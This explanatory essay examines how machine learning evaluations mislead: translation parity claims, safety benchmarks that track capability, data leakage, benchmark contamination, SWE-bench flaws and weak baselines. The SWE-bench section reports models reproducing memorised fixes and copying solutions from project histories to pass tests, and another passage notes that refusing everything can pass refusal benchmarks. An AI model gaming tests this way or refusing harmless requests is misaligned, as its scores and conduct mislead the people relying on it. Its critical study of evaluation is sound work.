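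Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, found another problem in the source texts. Only half of the 2,001 sentences came from Chinese articles. The rest came from English articles that people had translated into Chinese for WMT, so Microsoft's system was translating them back into English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, and the sentences originally written in Chinese had a more varied vocabulary.

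Five people ranked the human translation, Microsoft's and one from Google Translate, and could see the neighbouring sentences. They significantly preferred the human translation for sentences originally written in Chinese, but not for those originally written in English. When Toral and colleagues reanalysed Microsoft's own ratings for the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation also scored significantly higher. This is strong evidence against the parity claim, because the ratings came from the original raters and the reanalysis excluded only the sentences originally written in English, which don't belong in a test of translation from Chinese.

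The evidence about raters' expertise is weaker. Toral and colleagues compared two professional translators with three bilingual researchers who had no translation training. The professionals saw a much wider gap between human and machine translations and agreed with each other more often. The gap the researchers saw was not statistically significant. But there were only five raters, so personal differences could explain part of the contrast.

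In a later joint paper, *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020), the two groups of critics examined how much the result depends on the particular human translator. They ordered a second professional translation, which an English speaker then edited for fluency. Raters found it clearly less accurate than the first, and not significantly more accurate than the machine's, even when they judged whole articles. A bilingual member of the team, who didn't know which translation was which, then checked 150 sentences, counting each type of error at most once per sentence. The first human translation had 129 errors, the edited one 177 and the machine's 237. The machine made the most errors, but comparing it with only the second human translation could still have produced a tie on accuracy.

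Both changes are justified whatever the outcome, because people normally read news as whole articles and a test of translation from Chinese should use text originally written in Chinese. The critics said openly that they expected the human translators to win, and one could object that they chose changes to favor that result. WMT adopted both changes in 2019. Under the new rules, a Czech system that had beaten the human translation at WMT in 2018 did significantly worse than human translators.

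These results are weak evidence about how good translation systems are now. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, while current systems can work on whole documents, and the old tests have become too easy for them. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) subtitled their WMT report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". That year's competition covered 30 language pairs. They used harder source texts and whole documents, and professional annotators judged the results. For its *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026), Google also had professional translators mark errors while they could see the surrounding document, but the published comparison is with an earlier Google model, not with people.

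*Labadain-MedQA* (2026) compares human and machine translation on 100 medical documents in Tetun, a language of Timor-Leste. Raters gave both kinds of translation high marks for accuracy and fluency, but scored the human ones significantly higher on each. Far less text is available for training in Tetun than in Chinese or English, so this result doesn't settle whether machines have reached parity in widely used languages. Researchers who claim parity need to name the language, the kind of text and the people who judged the translations.

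### Safety benchmarks that follow capability

Developers also use benchmarks to show that their models are safe. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether these benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's general ability. They compared safety scores with capability scores in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled each benchmark to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, which gave a table B with one row per model.
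2. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmarks, PC₁, on which the models differed most. The capability score of model i is (B · PC₁)ᵢ. This one number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table.
3. They ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, then measured how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the same order, and −100% means the reverse.

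On every safety benchmark, a higher score means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Human supervision of AI on hard questions | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that try to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
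| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding social stereotypes | −37.3% |
| Sycophancy | Not simply agreeing with the user | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so the first four safety benchmarks rank models much as another capability benchmark would. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied are closely tied to capability. A developer could train a larger model, see its TruthfulQA score rise and announce progress on safety without doing any safety work. The researchers call this "safetywashing" and note that it can be unintentional.

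The choice of metric can cause the same confusion. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Developers sometimes measure this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where lower is better. If c is the stated confidence and p(c) is the share of answers given with that confidence that are right, then

Brier score = E[(p(c) − c)²] + E[p(c)(1 − p(c))].

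Only the first term measures calibration. A model that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.24. A model that is always 90% confident and right 95% of the time is slightly miscalibrated, but it gets a better Brier score, 0.05, because it is more accurate. Across the chat models, good Brier scores had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a metric based on the first term alone.

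Ren and colleagues accept that greater capability improves some safety properties. A model that knows more may make fewer dangerous mistakes, so a rising TruthfulQA score may reflect a real improvement even if it came from extra training. But they argue that capability also makes other things worse, as the WMDP and sycophancy results suggest, so the overall risk may not fall. They add that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models larger won't solve.

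Both sides can be right because they are discussing different claims. A new model may be more truthful than the last one even if the correlation is high. But a high correlation undermines the claim that a particular safety technique made the difference, unless the developer compares the same model with and without the technique. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good, since a meaningless test would also have one. Ren and colleagues call a correlation low if it is below 40%, but with only 26 models, a measured correlation of 40% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 70%.

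In a later study with more models, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 benchmarks that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly, whether positively or negatively, with capability benchmarks than with others of their own kind. Benchmarks that shared a safety label often ranked models quite differently. Two benchmarks with the same scoring format tended to rank models more similarly than two on the same subject.

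Desai and colleagues' clearest example is the accuracy score on BBQ, a benchmark of social bias. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. They found that BBQ accuracy correlates more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies report for new commercial models.

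Safety benchmarks may agree only weakly because a word like "bias" can cover several separate problems, so weak agreement doesn't prove that they are badly made. Desai and colleagues also found a pair of labels that worked as intended. Refusal benchmarks test whether a model turns down harmful requests, and a model could pass them by refusing everything. Over-refusal benchmarks test whether it also turns down harmless ones. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks, so reporting both makes it much harder to present excessive caution as safety.

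### Whether a benchmark can measure general ability

The broadest claims are about progress towards general AI. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, argue that benchmarks lack the construct validity to support them. Their argument starts from three premises about how researchers behave:

1. Researchers in many areas of AI give special weight to a few influential benchmarks.
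2. They treat these benchmarks as stand-ins for basic problems on the way to flexible, general AI.
3. They therefore read a record score as progress towards general AI.

Every benchmark is a limited set of questions that particular people chose, so its score supports claims only about similar questions. If so, no benchmark can be a general measure of progress.

The first premise can still hold even though Bean and colleagues found 445 papers with new or substantially changed benchmarks, because companies can rely on only a few of them, as they do with BBQ.

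A more serious objection to the premise about limited questions is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Ren and colleagues found that a single number explained 70.8% of the variation across 12 quite different benchmarks. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks of knowledge and of reasoning ranked models in much the same order. If one underlying ability drives performance on many tests, a good score on a few of them is evidence about others, including tests that nobody has written yet.

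This objection has some merit, but it supports a narrower claim than progress towards general AI. All 12 capability benchmarks consist of text questions with known answers, so the pattern might not hold for very different kinds of work. The calculation also sets the average on each benchmark to zero, which removes any weakness that all the models share. If every model failed at the same practical task, the capability score would still rank them from best to worst, but it would not reflect the failure. A general score can therefore help someone choose between models, but they still have to try the chosen model on the task they need it for.

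## Checking that the answers did not leak into the test

A test can measure the right problem and still give a false score if information about the answers reached the model beforehand. Researchers call this leakage. A leaky experiment usually looks normal because the researchers did test the model on data they had set aside, and the leak happened at an earlier step.

### Eight kinds of leakage

*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) collects examples of leakage from many sciences and sorts them into eight kinds. Each kind leaves signs that a reader can look for.

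1. There is no test set. Researchers score the model on the data they trained it on, and the paper describes no division of the data.
2. Researchers prepare the data before dividing it. If a disease is rare, they may balance the numbers by generating artificial patients from real ones. A real patient can then end up in the training data and a near-copy in the test set. In the code, the balancing step comes before the division.
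3. Researchers choose the features, meaning the measurements the model will use, before dividing the data. The choice then depends partly on what works in the test set. One fixed list of features, with no account of which cases produced it, is a warning sign.
4. The dataset contains duplicates, so the same record appears in both portions. A search for identical records will find them.
5. A feature gives the answer away. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether patients took drugs for high blood pressure. Typically a single feature does most of the work, and nobody would have it for a new patient.
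6. The model learns from the future, because some training cases are more recent than the test cases. This happens almost automatically when researchers divide dated records at random.
7. Test cases are related to training cases. One study put tissue images from the same patients in both portions, although it claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients. The score drops if researchers divide the data by patient instead of by image.
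8. The test set doesn't represent the population in the claim. An autism study left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. The paper's list of exclusions may reveal this.

Biased sampling is leakage only in a loose sense, since no answers reach the model. Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also inflates scores, through patterns that don't hold in the wider population.

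They suggest that authors answer 21 written questions to argue that the training and test data were cleanly separated, that every feature was legitimate, and that the test set matches the claim. Most papers address only the separation, and only partly. But nobody can check the answers without the code and data.

### How random numbers can predict almost perfectly

Choosing features too early can produce an excellent score from pure noise. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, 2009) demonstrates this with a simulation of 50 cases, half in each of two classes, where every case has 5,000 random numbers as predictors. The numbers are unrelated to the classes, so every method has a true error rate of 50% on new cases.

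With so few cases, researchers often use cross-validation instead of a single test set. They divide the cases into groups, train on all but one group, test on that group, and repeat until each group has had its turn. The mistake is to do this after choosing the predictors:

1. Use all 50 cases to find the 100 predictors that correlate best with the classes.
2. Run cross-validation with those 100 predictors.

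The apparent error is about 3%. With 50 cases, the correlation between a random predictor and the classes varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√49, or 0.14. The 100 most strongly correlated predictors out of 5,000 are the top 2%, so each has a correlation stronger than about 0.33 in either direction, purely by chance. These chance correlations hold across all 50 cases, including those later used for testing, so the same false pattern appears in every cross-validation group.

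The correct procedure repeats the choice of predictors each time:

1. Divide the 50 cases into groups.
2. Set one group aside.
3. Choose the best 100 predictors using only the remaining cases.
4. Train the model on those cases and those predictors.
5. Test it on the group set aside.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other group, then average the errors.

The estimated error is now about 50%, as it should be. Any other step that uses the answers, such as tuning settings or discarding awkward cases, also has to come after researchers set the test cases aside.

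### How common leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan's 2023 article drew on 22 reviews that had found leakage in 294 papers across 17 fields. The May 2024 update of Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* raised the total to 648 papers in 30 fields, based on 41 reviews. For example, 23 of 41 genomics papers used the test data to choose features. Leakage can go unnoticed for years. *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science*, from Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter AI Snake Oil, mentions an oncology paper in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone found the leak.

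The tally can't be used to estimate the share of all papers that leak, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that reported errors. Those reviews also differ widely. One found problems in 18 of 122 neuroimaging papers, and another in 156 of 171 papers on law. The true number of affected papers is probably higher than 648, since most reviewers read only the articles, not the code. The tally mainly covers scientists who apply machine learning to their own subjects, so it is weaker evidence about researchers who develop the methods. But expertise doesn't prevent the problem. Narayanan, a computer scientist, has acknowledged several such failures in his own applied work.

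### Civil war prediction

Political scientists have tried to predict civil wars from factors such as national income, poverty and form of government. Several reported that complex machine learning models greatly outperformed logistic regression, a decades-old method that combines weighted features into a probability. Kapoor and Narayanan found 12 papers on the subject that tested predictions on separate data and shared all of their code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and those four were the only ones that claimed complex models were better.

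The error in three of them came from filling in missing values. Muchlinski and colleagues estimated the missing values in their training and test data together, using the outcomes as well as the features, so each estimate in the test set could carry information about whether a war had begun. *(Ir)Reproducible Machine Learning*, Kapoor and Narayanan's 2021 draft, reports that over 95% of the values in this test set were missing, and that 70 of the 90 variables had no recorded values in it. Most of the model's test inputs were therefore estimates made using the outcomes.

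Two other teams then reached the same conclusion using a dataset whose missing values Muchlinski and colleagues had filled in. Their work inherited the flaw, so it did not independently confirm the result, although it seemed to. One of the teams, Wang, had set out to correct other errors in the original study.

In the fourth paper, Kaufman and colleagues gave their models every variable in a dataset except the outcome. Some of those variables were other researchers' records of civil wars. Once Kapoor and Narayanan removed these, no model did better than predicting that each country would stay as it was the year before.

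With the leaks repaired, the complex models were no better than logistic regression in three of the papers. In Wang's, their advantage in AUC shrank from 0.14 to 0.01. AUC is the probability that a model assigns more risk to a randomly chosen case of war than to a randomly chosen case of peace. Leakage had raised the scores of both kinds of model, but it raised the complex models' scores more, which created their apparent lead.

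Kapoor and Narayanan could reproduce the published results from the original code, almost exactly for three of the papers. They found the errors only by reading that code, because the articles didn't reveal them. Their corrections remove the evidence that these complex models predicted wars better than simpler ones, but don't prove that complex models never can.

### Contamination in language models

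Contamination is leakage in which benchmark questions or answers appear in a model's training data. Language models train on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are public. Outsiders usually can't inspect that text, so they look for indirect signs of contamination.

One method is to give a model a small hint and ask it to recite a question or its official answer. An exact match in some arbitrary detail is strong evidence that the model has seen the text. Failure to recite is weak evidence that it hasn't, because a model can benefit from text it can't repeat word for word.

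Researchers with access to training text can search it for questions that resemble those in the benchmark. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, cites a 2024 study by Riddell, Ni and Cohan that ran such a search for two sets of programming exercises. Models performed better on exercises that closely resembled their training text than on those that resembled it least, with gaps of 32% to 62.5%. Memorization may not explain the whole difference, since common exercises may also be easier.

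A third method uses questions too recent for the model to have seen. LiveCodeBench, for example, records when each programming problem appeared, so evaluators can compare scores on older and newer problems. A sudden drop in scores on problems published after the model's training data ends suggests contamination, provided the newer problems aren't harder.

Models can also benefit from practising a test's type of question without seeing the actual questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task*, found that newer models had an advantage over older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but seemed to have none on two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. When the researchers rewrote those two in MMLU's format, the same advantage appeared. The newer models had probably become better at multiple-choice questions in general rather than memorizing particular answers.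 Searching for copied text would not detect this practice. It isn't cheating, but it can make one model look more able than another that has practised less.

### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model a real bug report or request from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the program, and hidden tests check whether the fix works and the rest of the program still runs. Many of the original tasks were unclear or had unfair tests. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers per task, and in August 2024 released the 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. Scores on it became a standard part of announcements of new models.

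On 23 February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified and explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from flaws in the models or in the tasks. It chose 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each.

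They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct programs over details that weren't in the task description. One required a function named "get_annotation", though a programmer could fix the bug without it. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for behavior the task description didn't include. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests covered three. The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

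These percentages apply only to tasks that o3 often failed, and correspond to about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If none of those 82 could be solved fairly, a model that had not seen the answers could score at most about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that limit.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them depended on a new setting, "edit_only", that the task description didn't explicitly require. The model's written reasoning included the detail that the setting might have been introduced in about version 4.1 of the software, which suggests that the model had been trained on information about the project's later history.

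OpenAI then checked systematically for contamination. For each task, it used GPT-5 to prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns, trying to elicit details that could only have come from training. Each of the three models reproduced the official fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Gemini did so in one case when given only the task's identification number.

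Unfair tests make models look worse than they are, while memorized fixes make them look better, especially on the unfair tests, where remembering the right name can be the only way to pass. OpenAI showed that all three models were contaminated but didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. The findings therefore show only that a difference of a few points no longer meant much, not that the models were bad at programming.

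OpenAI advised developers to report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead, a newer benchmark from Scale AI. OpenAI's probe had found less contamination there, and no model had recited a complete fix. According to Ganhotra, the best scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and an OpenAI audit then found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation less than five months after making it, in *Separating signal from noise*, which The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* dates to 8 July 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying the solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

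Developers can prevent much of this leakage by keeping tasks private, but then outsiders can't check the tasks for flaws. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming benchmark, and Ganhotra objects that the company disclosed nothing about the benchmark's contents or vetting.

### Why reusing a test set may do little harm

Critics have long expected a slower form of leakage. Thousands of researchers use the same public test sets and keep only the changes that raise their scores. Over the years, their models could become fitted to those test questions even if nobody trains on them.

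In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) checked for leaked answers in two image benchmarks after almost a decade of heavy use. Models have to name the object in a photograph for ImageNet and sort tiny pictures into ten categories for CIFAR-10. The team followed the original instructions for building the test sets as closely as they could, drew new images from the same sources, and ran old and new models on them. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images than on the original test images for ImageNet, and 3 to 15 points lower for CIFAR-10.

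They separated the possible causes with a simple identity. Let L be the error rate, S the old test set and S′ the new one, and let D and D′ be the wider collections of images from which each comes. Then

L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)].

The first bracket is the effect of fitting models to the old test set, the second is any difference in difficulty between the two collections, and the third is chance. With 10,000 new ImageNet images, chance accounts for about one percentage point at most.

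The newest models lost slightly less accuracy than the older ones, and the order of the models hardly changed. If fitting to the test set were the main cause of the drop, the newest models should have lost the most, since they came after the most years of tuning. On ImageNet, the new accuracy was roughly 1.11 times the old accuracy minus 20.2 points, so a model that led by ten points on the old images led by about eleven on the new ones.

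Recht and colleagues think their new images were harder than the originals. To test this, they built three versions of the new ImageNet set from the same pool of photographs, which differed only in how often human workers had matched each image to its label. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original set for the version with the least agreement, 3.2 points lower for the middle one, and 2.1 points higher for the version with the most. This supports their explanation, though they couldn't rule out that years of reusing the original test set had inflated every model's score by a similar amount.

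Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions, offers a cleaner test. It splits each test set at random into two parts. Competitors see their scores on the first part throughout the contest, and the second part decides the winner. If competitors have fitted their entries to the first part, they should score higher on it than on the second. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), studied 120 competitions and found few substantial gaps between the two scores. Even among the best entries, the gap was typically below one percentage point of accuracy. Exceptions included a contest with only 90 test cases in the first part and one whose roughly 4,000 brain recordings came from just seven people.

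Statistics help to explain why large test sets stay reliable when many models are tested on them. If researchers try N models that they fixed in advance on n test questions, then with 95% probability no score differs from the model's true accuracy by more than √(ln(40N)/(2n)). For a million models and the 50,000 images in ImageNet's original test set, this limit is 1.3 percentage points. For the same number of models and the 444 questions of the argument test that BERT seemed to pass, it is 14 points. Researchers don't actually fix their models in advance, but Recht and colleagues suggest that similar reasoning applies because standard training methods produce a limited variety of models.

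These results are consistent with the evidence of widespread leakage. Kaggle competitors never see the hidden answers, somebody else divides the data, and a score on a large test reveals little about the answers to individual questions. The political scientists, however, had the whole dataset, and the language models had trained on the published solutions.

### Whether a reliable ranking can show that a system is safe

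The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, a co-author of the Kaggle study, uses such findings to defend benchmarks, with qualifications. He argues that model rankings often carry over from one dataset to another while absolute scores do not, so the rankings are the real contribution of benchmarks to science. In one experiment, researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs from scratch on ImageNot, a deliberately different collection of noisy web images, and the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

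Hardt doesn't extend this confidence to language models, because they have had different amounts of preparation for each test. His remedy is to give every model the same practice before testing it. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) reports a trial of this on 61 models and 24 benchmarks. Rankings of the models as released transferred poorly between benchmarks, but rankings after equal practice transferred well. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes Hardt as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but fixable.

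Rankings also fail when some models profit from a leak more than others, as the complex models did in the civil war papers.

Even a perfectly stable ranking doesn't show how often the best system fails. Suppose a buyer in 2019 needed an image classifier with an error rate below 20%. The top model on the original ImageNet images had an error rate of 17.1% and would have qualified. On the new images, it still ranked among the best three models, but its error rate was 27.8%. The buyer couldn't have corrected for this in advance, because researchers derived the formula for converting old scores into new ones by testing models on the new images.

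Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, distinguishes a compass, which helps developers move in the right direction, from a certificate, which justifies trust in a finished system. A developer who misreads a compass usually wastes some training time. If a regulator accepts a bad certificate, the people who use the system suffer the consequences, and the regulator, unlike a company, often can't try the system first.

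A ranking helps if one system on the list already has a good safety record in the same use. A new system that reliably ranks above it is probably acceptable too, as long as the ranking measures the relevant kind of failure and holds under the conditions of that use. A new kind of system has no such reference point. Giving every model the same practice before testing doesn't solve this, because it measures what a model could achieve after further training, while the public will use the model as released. Zhang and colleagues themselves recommend direct testing for assessing a model as released.

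## Checking the comparison: baselines, controls and chance

A claim of progress needs a sound test of the new method and also the score of whatever it is supposed to replace. The researchers who propose the method usually produce both. Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, warn that such comparisons usually favour the new method, though they don't think anyone intends this. Its inventors know it better than they know its rivals, and they choose the datasets, the metric and the baselines. In a study of survival prediction that Herrmann and colleagues cite, almost any method, even a simple baseline, could reach almost any rank depending on choices like these.

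A new method can outperform a baseline because the baseline is weak. *Ten ways to fool the masses with machine learning* (Minhas, Asif and Ben-Hur, 2019) gives some examples. If 2% of people have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is 98% accurate. On another problem, a deep network's 97% accuracy is less impressive if a simple linear classifier gets 95%. Researchers can also put a good baseline at a disadvantage by tuning their own method carefully and leaving the baseline at its default settings.

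Extra computing power can also make a method look better than it is. A method may beat the baseline because its inventors used a larger model, trained it for longer or let it write longer answers. Before crediting the method with the improvement, they would have to give the baseline the same resources or show how both scores change with the amount of computing used.

### The best of 20 runs

Even with a strong baseline and equal computing power per run, one method can beat another by luck. Suppose two methods both average 70% on a benchmark, and their scores with different random seeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. A researcher runs the old method once, runs the new one 20 times and reports the new method's best score.

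The best of N runs exceeds the average by m_N standard deviations, where

m_N = ∫ x · N · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(N−1) dx.

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the share of its area to the left of x. A run at x is the best if the other N − 1 runs all fall below x, which has probability Φ(x)^(N−1). Any of the N runs could be the best.

| Number of runs | Expected lead of the best run over the average |
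|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 5 | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 1.9 points |
| 100 | 2.5 points |

The researcher can therefore expect to report about 71.9% against 70.0%, a gain of 1.9 points from a method that is no better. The new method would look better in 20 of 21 such comparisons on average, because all 21 runs are equally likely to score highest and only one of them uses the old method.

If both methods get 20 runs, the best scores are about 71.9% each and the expected gain is zero. Comparing the averages is better still, because they depend less on one lucky run. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between two averages of n runs is

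(difference between the averages) ± t · s · √(2/n),

where s is the standard deviation between seeds and t is about 2.02 for 20 runs each. With s = 1, the interval extends 0.64 points either way. Two equal methods would rarely differ by more than that, while a real gain of 1.9 points would stand out clearly. The interval has to use every run, though. Putting one around the best run alone leaves the selection in place.

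Part of the best run's lead may be real, and a company could sensibly release the program that run produced. But the next person to use the method will get an ordinary run.

Tuning also means picking the best of many runs. If a researcher tries 20 settings for the new method and one for the baseline, luck alone can produce the same 1.9 points, and the baseline may also lose because nobody found good settings for it. In a fair comparison, the researcher gives each method the same number of trials, picks each method's best settings on the development set, and then measures those settings on the test set with fresh seeds.

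Readers can't always tell whether the tuning took place. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) describes experiments on recommender systems whose files listed several learning rates, the step sizes used in training. The tuning software used the default every time instead of the listed values, so some trials that were meant to differ were repeats of the same run. The auditors reran two of the systems and matched every published score to four decimal places, so an exact reproduction is little evidence that the tuning took place.

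### Recommender systems

Recommender systems suggest films, songs or products. In the late 2010s, many researchers reported that deep learning had improved them. Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, checked these reports in three steps:

1. They searched four leading conference series from 2015 to 2018 and found 18 papers that proposed a deep learning method for producing a short list of suggestions.
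2. They looked for working code and data, and wrote to the authors where either was missing. They could reproduce seven of the papers with reasonable effort.
3. They reran those seven with the settings that the original authors had found best, and added simple baselines. Some of these recommend what similar users liked, and another recommends the most popular items to everyone. They tried 35 combinations of settings for each baseline that had any to tune.

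Simple baselines often beat six of the seven methods. On one dataset, a neural method's top five suggestions included the item the user had chosen 42% of the time, compared with 54% for recommending the most popular items to everyone. The seventh method, Mult-VAE, beat the simple baselines by 10% to 20% but did not consistently beat SLIM, a linear method from 2011.

Another method, SpectralCF, had done extremely well on data that its developers had split into training and test sets. The paper described the split as random, but Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that it did not look random. When they made their own random splits, SpectralCF did worse than recommending the most popular items. In two other cases, the code used test scores to set the length of training, which is a form of leakage.

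Luck can't explain most of the auditors' results, although it may have favored the baselines because the auditors used the best of several simple methods. On two of the three datasets for one neural method, for instance, at least two baselines beat it on every measure.

*A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), an extended audit, covered 26 papers, 12 of them reproducible. With 50 tuning trials for each baseline and additional linear methods among the baselines, only one of the 12 neural methods clearly outperformed the older ones, and only on one dataset. *A Comparative Study of Recommender Systems under Big Data Constraints* (2025) cites a separate benchmark of more than fifteen models in which well-tuned traditional methods could also beat deep learning.

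The audits provide no evidence about the papers whose code was missing. The datasets were small, often a few hundred thousand ratings, so the results don't show how neural methods would perform on the far larger data of a streaming service or online shop. But the results do undermine the published evidence of progress and help explain how so many papers could report it. Several recent papers had used neural collaborative filtering, one of the weak neural methods, as their baseline. Researchers could therefore report an advance by beating it, even if their own method did worse than a tuned linear model.

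### Faster solutions to fluid equations

Weak baselines can be harder to spot when a paper applies machine learning to another science. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe how air and water move, and solve them approximately by dividing space into a grid. A finer grid gives a more accurate answer but takes longer. Machine learning researchers have trained neural networks to produce the answer faster.

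In *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024), two plasma physicists reviewed this work. They found 82 articles that compared the speed or cost of a neural network with that of a standard solver on an equation related to fluids, and 76 of these claimed that the network won. McGreivy and Hakim checked each claim against two rules:

1. Compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time. Researchers often time the slow, very accurate solver that produced their training data against a less accurate network. By that standard, a solver on a coarse grid could be hundreds of times faster than itself on a fine one.
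2. Compare with an efficient solver for that equation. Some standard solvers are orders of magnitude slower than others, and choosing a good one takes expertise.

In 60 of the 76 articles (79%), the comparison broke at least one rule. Another two may have done so, and 14 seemed fair. Reported gains tended to be smaller in the fair comparisons.

McGreivy and Hakim also repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, and the standard solver did better in seven. The most cited article had reported a speedup of up to 1,000 times, which fell to 7 times against an efficient solver on a much coarser grid. The second most cited had reported that its network was 24 times faster, but it was 10 times slower than the stronger baseline.

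The figure of 60 depends on the judgement of two people, though they counted an article as meeting a rule when they were unsure. The ten repeated comparisons came mainly from highly cited articles, so seven in ten isn't an estimate for the whole field. The review stopped in April 2023 and left out many other uses of machine learning in physics. In three of the ten cases the network kept some advantage, so the review doesn't show that the approach is useless. But even a fair speed comparison leaves out the computation needed to generate the training data and train the network. A user has to solve many similar problems before the network saves enough computation to make up for this.

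The same review contains unusually direct evidence that researchers leave out unfavourable comparisons. McGreivy and Hakim examined 60 articles on another kind of network, which is widely known to be slower than standard solvers. Only 8% of these mentioned relative speed or computing requirements in the abstract, compared with 80% of the 76 articles that claimed to outperform standard solvers. They think the causes include good intentions as well as publication bias, since people looking for uses of machine learning in science are less interested in reporting where it doesn't help.

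### Claimed gains in mathematical reasoning

Language models add another source of chance, because the same model can answer the same question differently each time. The random seed here determines the model's choice of words when it answers, not its training. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reran small open models on mathematics tests to see whether recently published gains were larger than this random variation.

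One popular test, AIME 2024, has only 30 questions, so one more right answer adds 3.3 points. Developers made many of the models by taking R1-Distill, a small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and training it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran each model with ten random seeds on the two AIME tests and three on MATH500, a set of 500 problems. They used the same software and hardware throughout, and the best settings for each model. The table gives the average score and, for AIME, the standard deviation between seeds.

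| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (the starting point) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 | 85.1 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 |

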